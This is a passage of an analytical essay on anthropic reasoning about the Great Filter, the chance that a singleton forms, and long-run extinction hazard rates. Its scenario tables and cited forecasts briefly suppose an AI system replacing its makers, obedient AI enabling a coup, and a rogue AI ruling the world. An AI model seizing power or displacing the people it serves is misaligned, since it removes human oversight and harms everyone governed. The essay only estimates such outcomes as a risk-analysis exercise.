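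The answer would change if biologists could narrow the range of p. If they established that p was 10^-18, 10^-19 or 10^-20, the chance of an empty sky would average 52 per cent with the low value of q and 0.2 per cent with the high one. Seeing an empty sky would then raise the probability of the low value from 10 to 96 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could fail if the uncertainty about past steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable were radically uncertain.

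### Why SIA places the filter ahead

Sandberg and colleagues don't weight hypotheses by how many observers they contain, as SIA does, and SIA gives a very different result. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, credit Katja Grace with noticing in 2010 that SIA favours a galaxy full of civilisations at our stage, and that if such a galaxy is silent, something must usually stop them later.

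Consider two invented worlds with the same number of stars.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 2 | 20,000 |
| Chance that each one expands (q) | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Expected number that expand | 1 | 1 |
| Relative weight under SIA | 1 | 10,000 |

Both worlds are equally likely to look empty, so the absence of visible aliens is not evidence for either. But the world with the late filter has 10,000 times as many people in our situation. If the estimator initially gives that world a probability of only 1 per cent, applying SIA raises it to 99 per cent. Like the Presumptuous Philosopher, she can reach this conclusion without examining any physical evidence, such as fossils.

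SIA cancelled the doomsday argument because a long human future and a short one contain equally many people with our birth rank. Here, though, the hypotheses differ in how many planets reach our stage, and SIA favours those on which many do. Since we see no aliens, that number can be large only if few civilisations expand, so SIA also favours hypotheses on which civilisations like ours have poor prospects.

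Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily avoid the conclusion. Suppose the estimator uses SSA and her reference class includes the inhabitants of expanding civilisations, who vastly outnumber everyone else. People at our stage then make up about 10,000 times as large a share of all observers in the late-filter world, so by the doomsday argument she favours that world as strongly as she would under SIA. If her reference class contains only people at our stage, the odds between the two worlds don't change.

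### Olson and Ord's formula

Olson and Ord worked out how far SIA should change an estimate of q. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear in unoccupied space. Expanding civilisations then appear at the rate γq. Each spreads in every direction at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and fills a sphere whose volume grows with v³. The fraction of space that is still unoccupied today is

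e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation and on the expansion of the universe. The number of civilisations that appear today in unoccupied space, as ours did, is proportional to γ times this fraction. SIA multiplies the prior by that number.

Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, which gives γ a prior proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the γ that SIA introduced and leaves P(q) × P(v) × e^(−γqv³s). Adding this up over all values of γ gives

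P(q) × P(v) / (qv³s)

The prior P(q) therefore becomes P(q)/q, and P(v) becomes P(v)/v³, each rescaled to add up to one. This is because civilisations at our stage can be common only if they leave room for one another. If q is a hundred times smaller, a hundred times as many of them can appear before expanding civilisations fill the space.

The result needs several assumptions besides SIA:

- The estimator's prior for γ covers a wide enough range. It must extend well below one civilisation per thousand cubic billion light years per billion years, and high enough for expanding civilisations to fill space even at the lowest q and v she considers.
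- Her priors for γ, q and v are independent of one another.
- Expanding civilisations all travel at about the same speed, don't stop until they meet one another or the expansion of the universe cuts them off, and leave no room for new civilisations like ours.
- Every civilisation at our stage faces the same q, and humanity is a typical case.

The illustrative prior used earlier was 90 per cent for q = 0.5 and 10 per cent for q = 0.005. Dividing each probability by its q gives weights of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.005 = 20, so the probability of the low value rises to 20/21.8, or about 92 per cent. Without SIA, the silence raised it only to 11 per cent. Humanity's overall chance of expanding, averaged over the two values, falls from 45 per cent to under 5 per cent.

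The lowest value of q that the estimator takes seriously can dominate the result. If she moved one percentage point of her prior from q = 0.5 to q = one in a billion, the new value would have a weight of 10 million, compared with about 22 for the other two combined. Very few people could justify choosing either 1 per cent or zero over the other as the prior for such a value, so the formula shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

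### A survey of the sky, and our own expansion

In Olson and Ord's model, a thorough search that found no expanding civilisations would have no effect on q, because it would limit only the rate at which they appear, γq. A low q with a high γ predicts the same number of expanding civilisations as a high q with a low γ.

Finding no visible aliens changes the estimate of how fast civilisations expand. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the expansion speed v is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Dividing by v³ makes the low speed 99.9 per cent probable. But slow civilisations would be visible long before they arrived, so if they were also common, we should see many of them. Seeing none is evidence against civilisations being both slow and common. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of expanding civilisations in view that the search could detect.

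| Share that the search would detect | Probability that v is 0.1, if the search finds none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

Olson and Ord propose testing SIA by its prediction of a low speed. If engineers find that spacecraft can travel between galaxies at close to the speed of light, SIA's pessimism about q would also be discredited. The table shows that a better search weakens the prediction, and therefore the test, and Olson and Ord do not settle how much existing telescopes would have detected.

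If humanity began to expand, the estimate of q would return to its original value. Expansion is a hundred times as likely if q is 0.5 as if it is 0.005, so the probability of the low value would fall from 92 per cent back to 10 per cent. In the formula, multiplying P(q)/q by q gives P(q) again. Olson and Ord note that this evidence would come too late to guide anyone through the dangers before expansion.

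### Expanding civilisations as a deadline

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use similar assumptions to explain why humanity appeared so early. If a planet must complete n hard steps, its chance of doing so grows with the nth power of the time available. Planets around long-lived stars should then produce most civilisations, and 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

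Expanding civilisations would explain why we arose so early in the universe's history. Once they have filled space, no new civilisation can arise in an empty region, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen early. Hanson and colleagues fit their model to the date of our arrival, the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

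In the model, finding a quiet neighbour would also suggest that q is low, which is the same kind of bad news as a fossil on Mars. If civilisations that don't expand last a million years, we should expect another to have existed in our galaxy at some time only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations go on to expand. We should expect one to be active there now only if fewer than about one in 10 million do.

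Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which civilisations appear, which amounts to SSA with only civilisations at our stage in the reference class. The strength of their argument for a deadline then depends on how surprising our early date would be without one. If, for illustration, half of all civilisations appear by today with a deadline and 1 per cent without one, our early date counts 50 to 1 in favour of a deadline. But if the small, dim stars known as red dwarfs can't support observers, most long-lived planets drop out of the calculation. The 1 per cent might then be 10 per cent, and the evidence for a deadline would be only 5 to 1.

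Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, argues that red dwarfs below a certain mass don't produce observers. Red dwarfs make up about three-quarters of all stars, yet we live around a larger star and in the first 0.1 per cent of the period in which stars shine. In his analysis, the evidence favours this explanation over luck by a factor of about 1,600. Even on his most conservative assumptions, stars with less than about a third of the Sun's mass probably don't produce observers.

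Barren red dwarfs would weaken the case for expanding aliens, but Kipping infers that they are barren from the same facts that Hanson and colleagues try to explain. We can't use our early date both to show that red dwarfs are barren and as further evidence about aliens. Kipping's inference also treats us as typical observers. Under SIA, the number of people around stars like the Sun at this date is the same whether or not red dwarfs have inhabitants, so our position isn't evidence about whether they do, just as the chimpanzees made no difference in Olum's example. Direct observations of the atmospheres of planets around red dwarfs would be more useful, because they don't depend on a choice between SSA and SIA.

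The estimate of the number of hard steps has a similar problem. Hanson and colleagues base it partly on the 1.1 billion years for which the Earth should remain habitable, which treats us as typical of civilisations on planets like ours. But they then calculate how early we are among civilisations on *all* planets. If they used the wider class for both calculations, our position around a fairly short-lived star would be evidence for fewer hard steps, and we would seem less early.

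SIA has clearer implications for whether other civilisations expand. In Olson and Ord's model, before any search for aliens, it makes the occupied fraction of space equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so the average is one half. This average is close to Hanson and colleagues' estimate but doesn't depend on our early date. An estimator who accepts SIA should therefore expect space to contain many expanding civilisations but doubt that ours will become one. Under SSA with a reference class of only civilisations at our stage, a universe with many of them gets no extra weight, and the estimator can think it likely that we are alone, unless she takes our early date as evidence against this.

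### Simulated observers

These calculations assume that everyone who seems to be at our stage really is. In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs detailed simulations of people like its ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He reasoned that a mature civilisation could simulate an enormous number of people with a tiny share of its computing power, so if even a few civilisations did this, simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated people.

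Applying SIA requires counting simulated people in our situation too. The two worlds described earlier have 2 and 20,000 civilisations at our stage, and each has one expected expansion. If, for illustration, an expanding civilisation simulates as many such people as a trillion civilisations at our stage would contain, the early-filter world has a trillion and 2 civilisations' worth of people in our situation, and the late-filter world has a trillion and 20,000. These totals are almost equal, so SIA no longer favours the late filter.

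The same thing happens in Olson and Ord's formula. The number of simulated people depends on how many civilisations expand, so it depends on γq instead of γ alone. The factor of 1/q disappears and the estimator returns to her original P(q).

Under SIA, even strong doubt that simulated minds would be conscious makes little difference. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are observers, they still add the equivalent of a million civilisations to each world, on average. The late-filter world is then favoured by only 1.02 to 1.

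However, this reply offers little reassurance about our future. SIA now makes it almost certain that we are in a simulation, and most simulations would probably end before their civilisations spread across galaxies, because simulating that stage would take far more computing power than simulating ours. If we assume that we are *not* in a simulation, only unsimulated people count, and SIA again favours the late filter by 10,000 to 1.

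### Expansion, survival and singletons

A low q means that few civilisations expand, but many could still survive without expanding. Olson and Ord conclude that a harmless cause, such as a general preference for staying at home, could not explain the whole shift. If q is the product of several independent probabilities that every civilisation faces, SIA divides the prior for each probability by that probability's value. One of these is the probability of surviving until the technology for expansion exists, so SIA always lowers the estimate of that probability if there is any uncertainty about it.

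The estimate of survival may fall very little, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of surviving until expansion is possible is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, and the chance of expanding after that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.0005. Applying the formula to each lowers the average chance of survival from 75 to 72 per cent, and the average chance of expanding, given survival, from 25 to 0.1 per cent. The formula mostly lowers whichever probability could be extremely small. An estimator will therefore become much more worried about extinction if they think it might be nearly universal, but will mostly conclude that civilisations stay at home if they think staying at home might be nearly universal.

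A stable singleton is the most plausible way for a civilisation to survive and stay at home, because it could forbid anyone to leave. Hanson's argument for expansion applies only while a society is internally competitive enough for its members to hold and act on different views. Without a singleton, everyone in every civilisation would have to remain unwilling or unable to leave for billions of years.

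Such singletons could explain the absence of visible aliens only if nearly every civilisation formed one and nearly all of them lasted. Bostrom points out that a civilisation might change its mind after fifty thousand years. Even a singleton with a 1 per cent chance of allowing expansion in any million years would have about a 1-in-23,000 chance of preventing it for a billion years. Singletons of the ordinary historical kind, which might last a few centuries, would not explain the absence.

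Suppose the estimator considers five hypotheses about what happens to most civilisations at our stage. The table below gives an invented prior for each hypothesis, then its probability after updating on the absence of visible aliens, with and without SIA. The column without SIA uses the 40 possible values of p from the earlier model.

| Usual fate of civilisations | q | Prior | Silence, no SIA | SIA |
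|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die out, and nothing expands | 0.01 | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| Survive under a singleton that stays at home | 0.01 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Survive under a singleton that expands | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 4% |
| Survive as several powers that expand | 0.5 | 45% | 44% | 5% |
| AI system replaces its makers and expands | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The evidence changes the relative odds of two rows only if their values of q differ. Extinction therefore remains twice as likely as a singleton that stays at home, as it was in the prior, and the odds between an expanding singleton and several expanding powers are also unchanged. Permanent stagnation and endless collapse would belong with the first two rows, because neither produces anything for us to see.

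Under SIA, humanity's chance of surviving falls from 80 to 39 per cent, but its chance of surviving under a singleton barely changes, from 35 to 34 per cent. These results depend on the priors for the first two rows. With priors of 5 per cent for extinction and 10 per cent for the singleton that stays at home, the chance of survival would fall only from 85 to 69 per cent, and the chance of survival under a singleton would rise from 40 to 63 per cent.

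The last row shows why an AI system that destroys its makers is a poor explanation for the absence of visible aliens. If the system then spread through space, it would be as visible as its makers would have been. To act as the Great Filter, it would also have to shut down or never spread. None of this makes such a system less dangerous to the civilisation that builds it.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand in ways that produce only weak signals, so the absence of galaxies with obvious large-scale engineering does not rule out such expansion. It recommends searching for faint signs of technology and for alien artefacts, for instance in images of the Moon.

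Whether this changes the table depends on what quiet machines do to planets like the Earth. SIA shifts q because we appeared in an unoccupied region, whether or not we can see the occupied ones. If the machines use up every planet they reach, they prevent new civilisations as effectively as visible colonists do, and the last row still falls to 1 per cent. If they leave planets like ours alone, they do not reduce the number of civilisations at our stage. Treating their effective q as 0.01 would then raise that row from 10 to 38 per cent.

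## Estimating whether a singleton will form

The last table used invented priors for singletons. To replace them, an estimator can start with Bostrom's reasons for thinking that a singleton is more likely than not. Political units have grown larger over thousands of years. New technology may make it easier to watch and control a whole population. A breakthrough could put one power far ahead of the rest, and after a catastrophe, governments might decide that they need a common authority.

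### The growth of political units

Bostrom describes a trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's regional alliances, and says that extending it leads to a singleton. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimates that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them villages, and has since fallen to 193.

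If the number of units fell at a constant rate, it halved about every 310 years. At that rate, about 125 units would remain in 2200, and only one about 2,300 years after the lecture. Carneiro also expects a world state, if one ever forms, to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. The trend is therefore very weak evidence for a singleton by 2200, even if it continues.

Some anthropologists think such trends can be extended into the future. Denton, in *Long-Range Forecasts of Society and Culture*, notes that hundreds of cultural trends go back thousands of years, and finds it intuitive that they can be projected forward. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used 289 archaeological cases to forecast political integration. A large sample makes us more confident about the past trend, but no past society has gone through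 the last step, from a few world powers to one. The recent trend has also been towards more independent states, largely because empires broke up. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 members now.

Carneiro's explanation of the trend is more useful than the curve. Villages fought each other in the Amazon forest and on the coast of Peru, but states arose only on the coast. In the forest, defeated villagers could move away and clear new land. The Peruvian coastal valleys had desert on both sides, mountains at one end and the sea at the other, so once they were full, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages there became chiefdoms and later kingdoms.

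On this theory, the Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley, because no habitable land is left to flee to. Space settlement would again give people somewhere to go, as in the Amazon. A singleton therefore seems more likely to form before independent settlements exist beyond its reach than afterwards. Distance within the solar system is a modest obstacle, since a signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, but a reply from the nearest star would take more than eight years. An interstellar singleton could hardly govern by issuing orders, and would have to send out settlers or machines that already shared its goals and would keep them.

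Carneiro also explains why large units break up. In the 1500s the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, had conquered its neighbours but left their chiefs in office, and one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, avoided this by replacing lesser chiefs with his brothers and sons. A world government would face Coosa's problem on a much larger scale, and might be only a temporary alliance until it had loyal officials everywhere.

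### Surveillance, cryptography and deterrence

Bostrom suggests that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could solve this problem and make a singleton permanently stable. But he adds that as more of life and the economy moves online, cryptography may make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control.

How much cryptography lowers the estimate depends on what the singleton has to monitor. Encryption can hide messages and payments, but not a missile factory or a large data centre. It also offers little protection against a government that can question people with a reliable lie detector. Cryptography should therefore greatly lower the estimated chance of a dictatorship that needs to know what everyone is planning. It should matter much less for an authority that only inspects weapons, and hardly matters for a singleton held together by convergent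 values.

Nuclear deterrence makes conquest harder. A weaker state with nuclear weapons doesn't need anywhere to flee to, because it can threaten an attacker with more damage than conquest would be worth. The process that produced Carneiro's kingdoms could therefore stop well before it produces a single power. A would-be conqueror would have to find and disable nearly all of its rivals' weapons, or persuade the rivals to give way. A singleton could still form by agreement, and the fear of nuclear war might even encourage this.

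### Agreement after a catastrophe

Carneiro doubts that agreement can work. In an interview published with the lecture, he says societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) accepts that government over several communities usually begins with conquest or the threat of it, but disputes that war is necessary. Independent communities have also united because a nearby power threatened to attack them.

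This exception is less encouraging for a world government than it looks, because a union of all states would have no neighbour to fear, so some other shared danger would have to unite them. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow as problems that only a singleton can solve become more obvious, for instance after a devastating war. He also allows that informed resistance will make a singleton less likely if creating one looks more dangerous than doing without one.

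The two world wars are the best available test of whether a global catastrophe leads to a singleton. They led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and neither became one. If we assume beforehand that every probability of success is equally likely, two failures in two attempts imply a 1-in-4 chance that the next comparable catastrophe produces a singleton. Two cases can't support a firm figure, and a nuclear war would differ from both. It might create more demand for a world government while destroying the communications and administration needed to run one.

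### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A singleton could form without agreement if one power gained a decisive technological lead. Bostrom argues that a power with such a lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when the United States neither conquered the Soviet Union nor prevented it from building a bomb. An estimate therefore needs both the probability that someone gains such a lead and the probability that they then use it successfully.

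In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a research essay that describes itself as speculative, the leader does not have to attack anyone. At present, economic output can't quickly be turned into more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all work, output could buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth might keep accelerating. The essay illustrates this with the equation

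Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while everyone else together has 40 per cent and grows at 2 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
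|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% a year |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% a year |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% a year |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% a year |

The equation gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so it must fail before then. Nearly all of the leader's advantage also comes in the last few years, when growth is far faster than any in history. Forethought says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. In July 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the world economy would be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI. At that rate output doubles in just under ten years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

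The leader in the table also begins with more than half of world output. Forethought explains that this matters because if a country with 25 per cent tried to grow on its own, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain's gain did not make it a singleton, and other countries copied its machines.

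The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries can buy, study or steal the technologies that the leader has to invent. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, and the new robots would then be built abroad too. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make the United States richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's export controls on AI chips.

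Such a bloc would be a singleton only if its members came under one authority, and they might have reason to fear one another. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to form a bloc at all. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would avoid this problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

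Forethought also considers what would happen if a small group seized power in the leading country. Obedient AI systems could run the government and much of the economy for the group, which would no longer need the cooperation of officials who might refuse orders. They would do for a modern ruler what Powhatan's relatives did for him. A group like this might also be willing to make its own country poorer in order to dominate others. However, a coup in one country creates a dictatorship, not a singleton. If such a coup had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the country then had a 20 per cent chance of subduing the rest of the world, this route would add only 2 percentage points to the probability of a singleton. (Both figures are illustrative.)

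Outgrowing the world would also be slow enough for rivals to notice, and Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would use force to stop it. A country with 1 per cent of world output and a hundred nuclear missiles can still threaten the dominance of a country with the other 99 per cent. The leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

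### How long technological leads last

All these routes depend on staying ahead, so the length of actual leads in AI is relevant evidence. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top score for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, citing a count by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, that the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

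Some of those changes may be noise. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error spanning about ten points. But the uncertainty about who was ahead is evidence that nobody was far ahead.

Leads between countries have been more stable. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The 17 changes are therefore evidence mainly against a singleton created by one company, and are much weaker evidence about whether the United States could stay ahead of China.

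The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose two economies follow the same path seven months apart. The leader is 2 per cent larger if output doubles every 20 years, 22 per cent larger if it doubles every two years, and 128 times as large if it doubles every month. Short leads today are therefore reassuring only if growth is unlikely to become that fast.

Forethought's calculation for a single company shows how hard this route is. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. If this capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so the company would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine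 years. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI systems first improve their own software very rapidly. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* had a median forecast of 7 per cent from 32 people. The mean was 14 per cent, so a few of them thought it much more likely.

The index also measures how well models do on tests, not political power. To rule, a developer would need chips, electricity, factories, money and some means of coercion, and it would have to overcome or win over the government of the country where its data centres are. Anyone who pays for access can use a released model, including the developer's rivals. Metaculus forecasters give only an 11 per cent chance that the first AGI will come from a group that is part of a government project, so the developer with the technical lead will probably not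 have legal authority at the start. The index could also understate how long leads last, because a company may keep its best system for its own use. The count of 17 changes would not reveal a long secret lead, which would be more worrying than a short public one.

### Adding the routes together

The estimator can now give each route a probability, as before counting it only in futures where the routes above it in the table have not produced a singleton. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some power gains a decisive lead by 2200, and a 50 per cent chance that it then uses the lead to create a singleton. The route through conquest or a technological lead then has a 15 per cent chance of producing a singleton.

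| Route | Chance, if no earlier route has succeeded | Added to the total | Futures left without a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest or a technological lead | 15% | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Agreement | 10% | 8.5% | 76.5% |
| Convergence of values | 5% | 3.8% | 72.7% |

The total is 27 per cent, less than the 30 per cent she would get by adding up the second column. The difference grows with the probabilities. If they were 50, 40 and 30 per cent, adding them would give an impossible 120 per cent, but the correct total would be 79 per cent.

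Some futures could belong in more than one row. For example, a leading power might make the others sign a treaty, which the estimator could count as a technological lead if the others could not refuse, and as agreement otherwise. Whatever rule she chooses, the figure for agreement must apply only to the worlds that remain once the first row is removed. In those worlds nobody used a decisive lead successfully, so several powers can probably still defend themselves. An estimator who arrived at 10 per cent by imagining treaties imposed by a dominant power would count the same futures twice.

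Convergence has the lowest estimate here because shared values don't guarantee shared decisions. Two governments may each care most about their own citizens' safety and arm against each other for that reason. For a singleton to form this way, everyone would have to want roughly the same outcome for the whole world, including who gets what.

A total of 27 per cent by 2200 is compatible with Bostrom's view, because his hypothesis has no deadline. Suppose that a singleton forms at a constant rate s of 0.2 per cent a year, and that civilisation ends without one at a constant rate m of 0.1 per cent a year. The chance that a singleton forms within t years is

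s / (s + m) × (1 − e^(−(s + m)t))

This gives 27 per cent for the 174 years from 2026 to 2200. As t grows, the chance approaches s / (s + m), or 67 per cent. If independent space settlements made a singleton impossible after 2500, the chance would stop rising at 51 per cent. Two people who accept the same yearly rates can therefore still disagree about the singleton hypothesis if they have different expectations about space settlement.

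### Published forecasts

The few published estimates are for different events, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), which closes in 2035 and is due to be resolved in 2050, concerns a singleton "as opposed to a multipolar world". It is conditional on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If an estimator gives such AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time, a forecast of 33 per cent implies a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI results in a singleton. She would then add the chance that a singleton forms in some other way.

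*There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is a play-money prediction market on whether the first superintelligent AI system will become more powerful than any single government before a second such system exists. The market could resolve yes without a singleton if several governments together could still resist the system. A democratic world state would be a singleton but would not make the market resolve yes.

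In 2023, the forecaster Peter Wildeford published probabilities, which he called very tentative, for what the world will be like in 2100. He gave 9 per cent to a singleton controlled by a rogue AI system and 4 per cent to one controlled by a dictatorship that had used AI to take power. His total for a singleton is at least 13 per cent, because he gave another 11 per cent to futures transformed by AI without specifying how the world would be governed. He gave 73 per cent to a world broadly like today's.

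| Estimate | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A singleton of any kind | None | Over 50% |
| Metaculus | A singleton results from transformative AI | 2050 | 50% in October 2024, 33% in November 2025 |
| *There will be only one superintelligence* | One AI system surpasses every single government before a second exists | None | 64% in December 2025 |
| Wildeford | A singleton under a rogue AI system or an AI-enabled dictatorship | 2100 | 13% |

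The fall from 50 to 33 per cent on Metaculus is hard to interpret. The number of forecasters rose from 54 to 59 over the same period. The range around the 50 per cent forecast was 17 to 74 per cent. If it covered the middle half of the forecasts, as such ranges on Metaculus usually do, the forecasts near the middle were about two points apart, and five newcomers with low forecasts would have moved the median by only about five points. Earlier forecasters probably revised their views or were given less weight, but the figures don't show why.

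Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on such a question. Someone who answered in 2023 may wait 27 years for a score, and one of the scores uses only forecasts in place three days after the question opened. Even a prompt score would hardly reward extra effort. Under a common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster says 33 per cent when careful research would have led her to 40, her expected penalty rises by 0.07², or about 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1.

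Using real money would not solve this. Suppose a contract costs 33 cents and pays a dollar in 2050 if a singleton has formed, and the true probability is 40 per cent. A buyer in 2026 can expect a return of 0.8 per cent a year, less than a savings account often pays. She may also be unable to collect, because a singleton hostile to its subjects might not honour the contract. That risk lowers the price traders will pay for contracts on the outcomes that matter most.

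Questions that resolve sooner would give forecasters better incentives and still help the estimator. Examples include whether any company will lead Epoch AI's index for a full year before 2030, whether the gap between American and Chinese models will exceed 14 months, and whether a government will take control of a leading AI developer. These bear on the first row of the routes table. The other two rows would need different questions, such as whether the nuclear powers will accept inspections that none of them can veto.

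## How a singleton would change the chance of survival

Someone who has estimated the probability of a singleton still needs to estimate the chance of survival with one and without one. They might guess both chances directly for a period of a century or two, but over longer periods the chances depend mainly on whether the hazard rate falls, and how fast.

### Why the hazard rate has to fall

In 2020 Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) quotes this among several alarmingly high estimates. Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive, and he doesn't expect the risk to stay so high, so it is used here only as an illustration. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction in every century, its chance of lasting ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. If the chance of extinction were 1 per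 cent a century, humanity's chance of lasting that long would be 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving a million years is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. Even if people created no dangers, natural hazards would leave humanity only about a 17 per cent chance of lasting that long at the highest extinction rate cited earlier for mammals, 1.8 per million species-years.

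Let h₁ be the hazard in the first century, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… Since 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), this product is never larger than e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)). If the hazards add up to infinity, the chance is therefore zero. If they have a finite sum and none equals one, the chance is above zero, because from some century onwards the remaining hazards add up to some R less than one, and the chance of surviving all of those is at least 1 − R.

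| Hazard per century | Survive 1,000 years | Survive a million years | Survive indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/6 | 16% | Almost nil | 0 |
| Always 1% | 90% | Almost nil | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 … | 60% | 19% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 … | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the third row, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for its sum to be finite. In the last row, it halves every century, so it adds up to only 1/3 and nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries. A reasonable chance of surviving to a given date requires the hazards up to that date to add up to a small number. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total must be about 0.69.

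### Rivalry and competition

Some hazards exist only because of rivalry. Two powers may both prefer a world without a weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the other will. Bostrom puts arms races first among the problems a singleton could solve, and notes that they are costly even when they don't end in war.

Suppose rivalry between powers causes 60 per cent of the one-in-six hazard. A singleton that ended this rivalry and changed nothing else would cut the hazard to 6.7 per cent a century and raise the chance of lasting ten centuries from 16 to 50 per cent. To cut the hazard to 1 per cent, it would have to remove 94 per cent of it, so it would also have to deal with accidents, individuals who want to do harm, and its own mistakes.

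Competition could also ruin the future without killing anyone. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores scenarios in which unrestrained evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates the kinds of beings we care about. Suppose two populations start at the same size, and one spends part of its resources on art and leisure while the other spends everything on growth. If the second grows 1 per cent faster each year, it will outnumber the first by about 21,000 to one after a thousand years. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing growth or limiting reproduction. Several independent powers would find this harder, because any power that restrained itself would fall behind the others.

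This benefit may not affect the survival figure. The fast-growing population would still be humanity's descendants, so an estimator who counts only survival would give the singleton no credit for preventing that outcome.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

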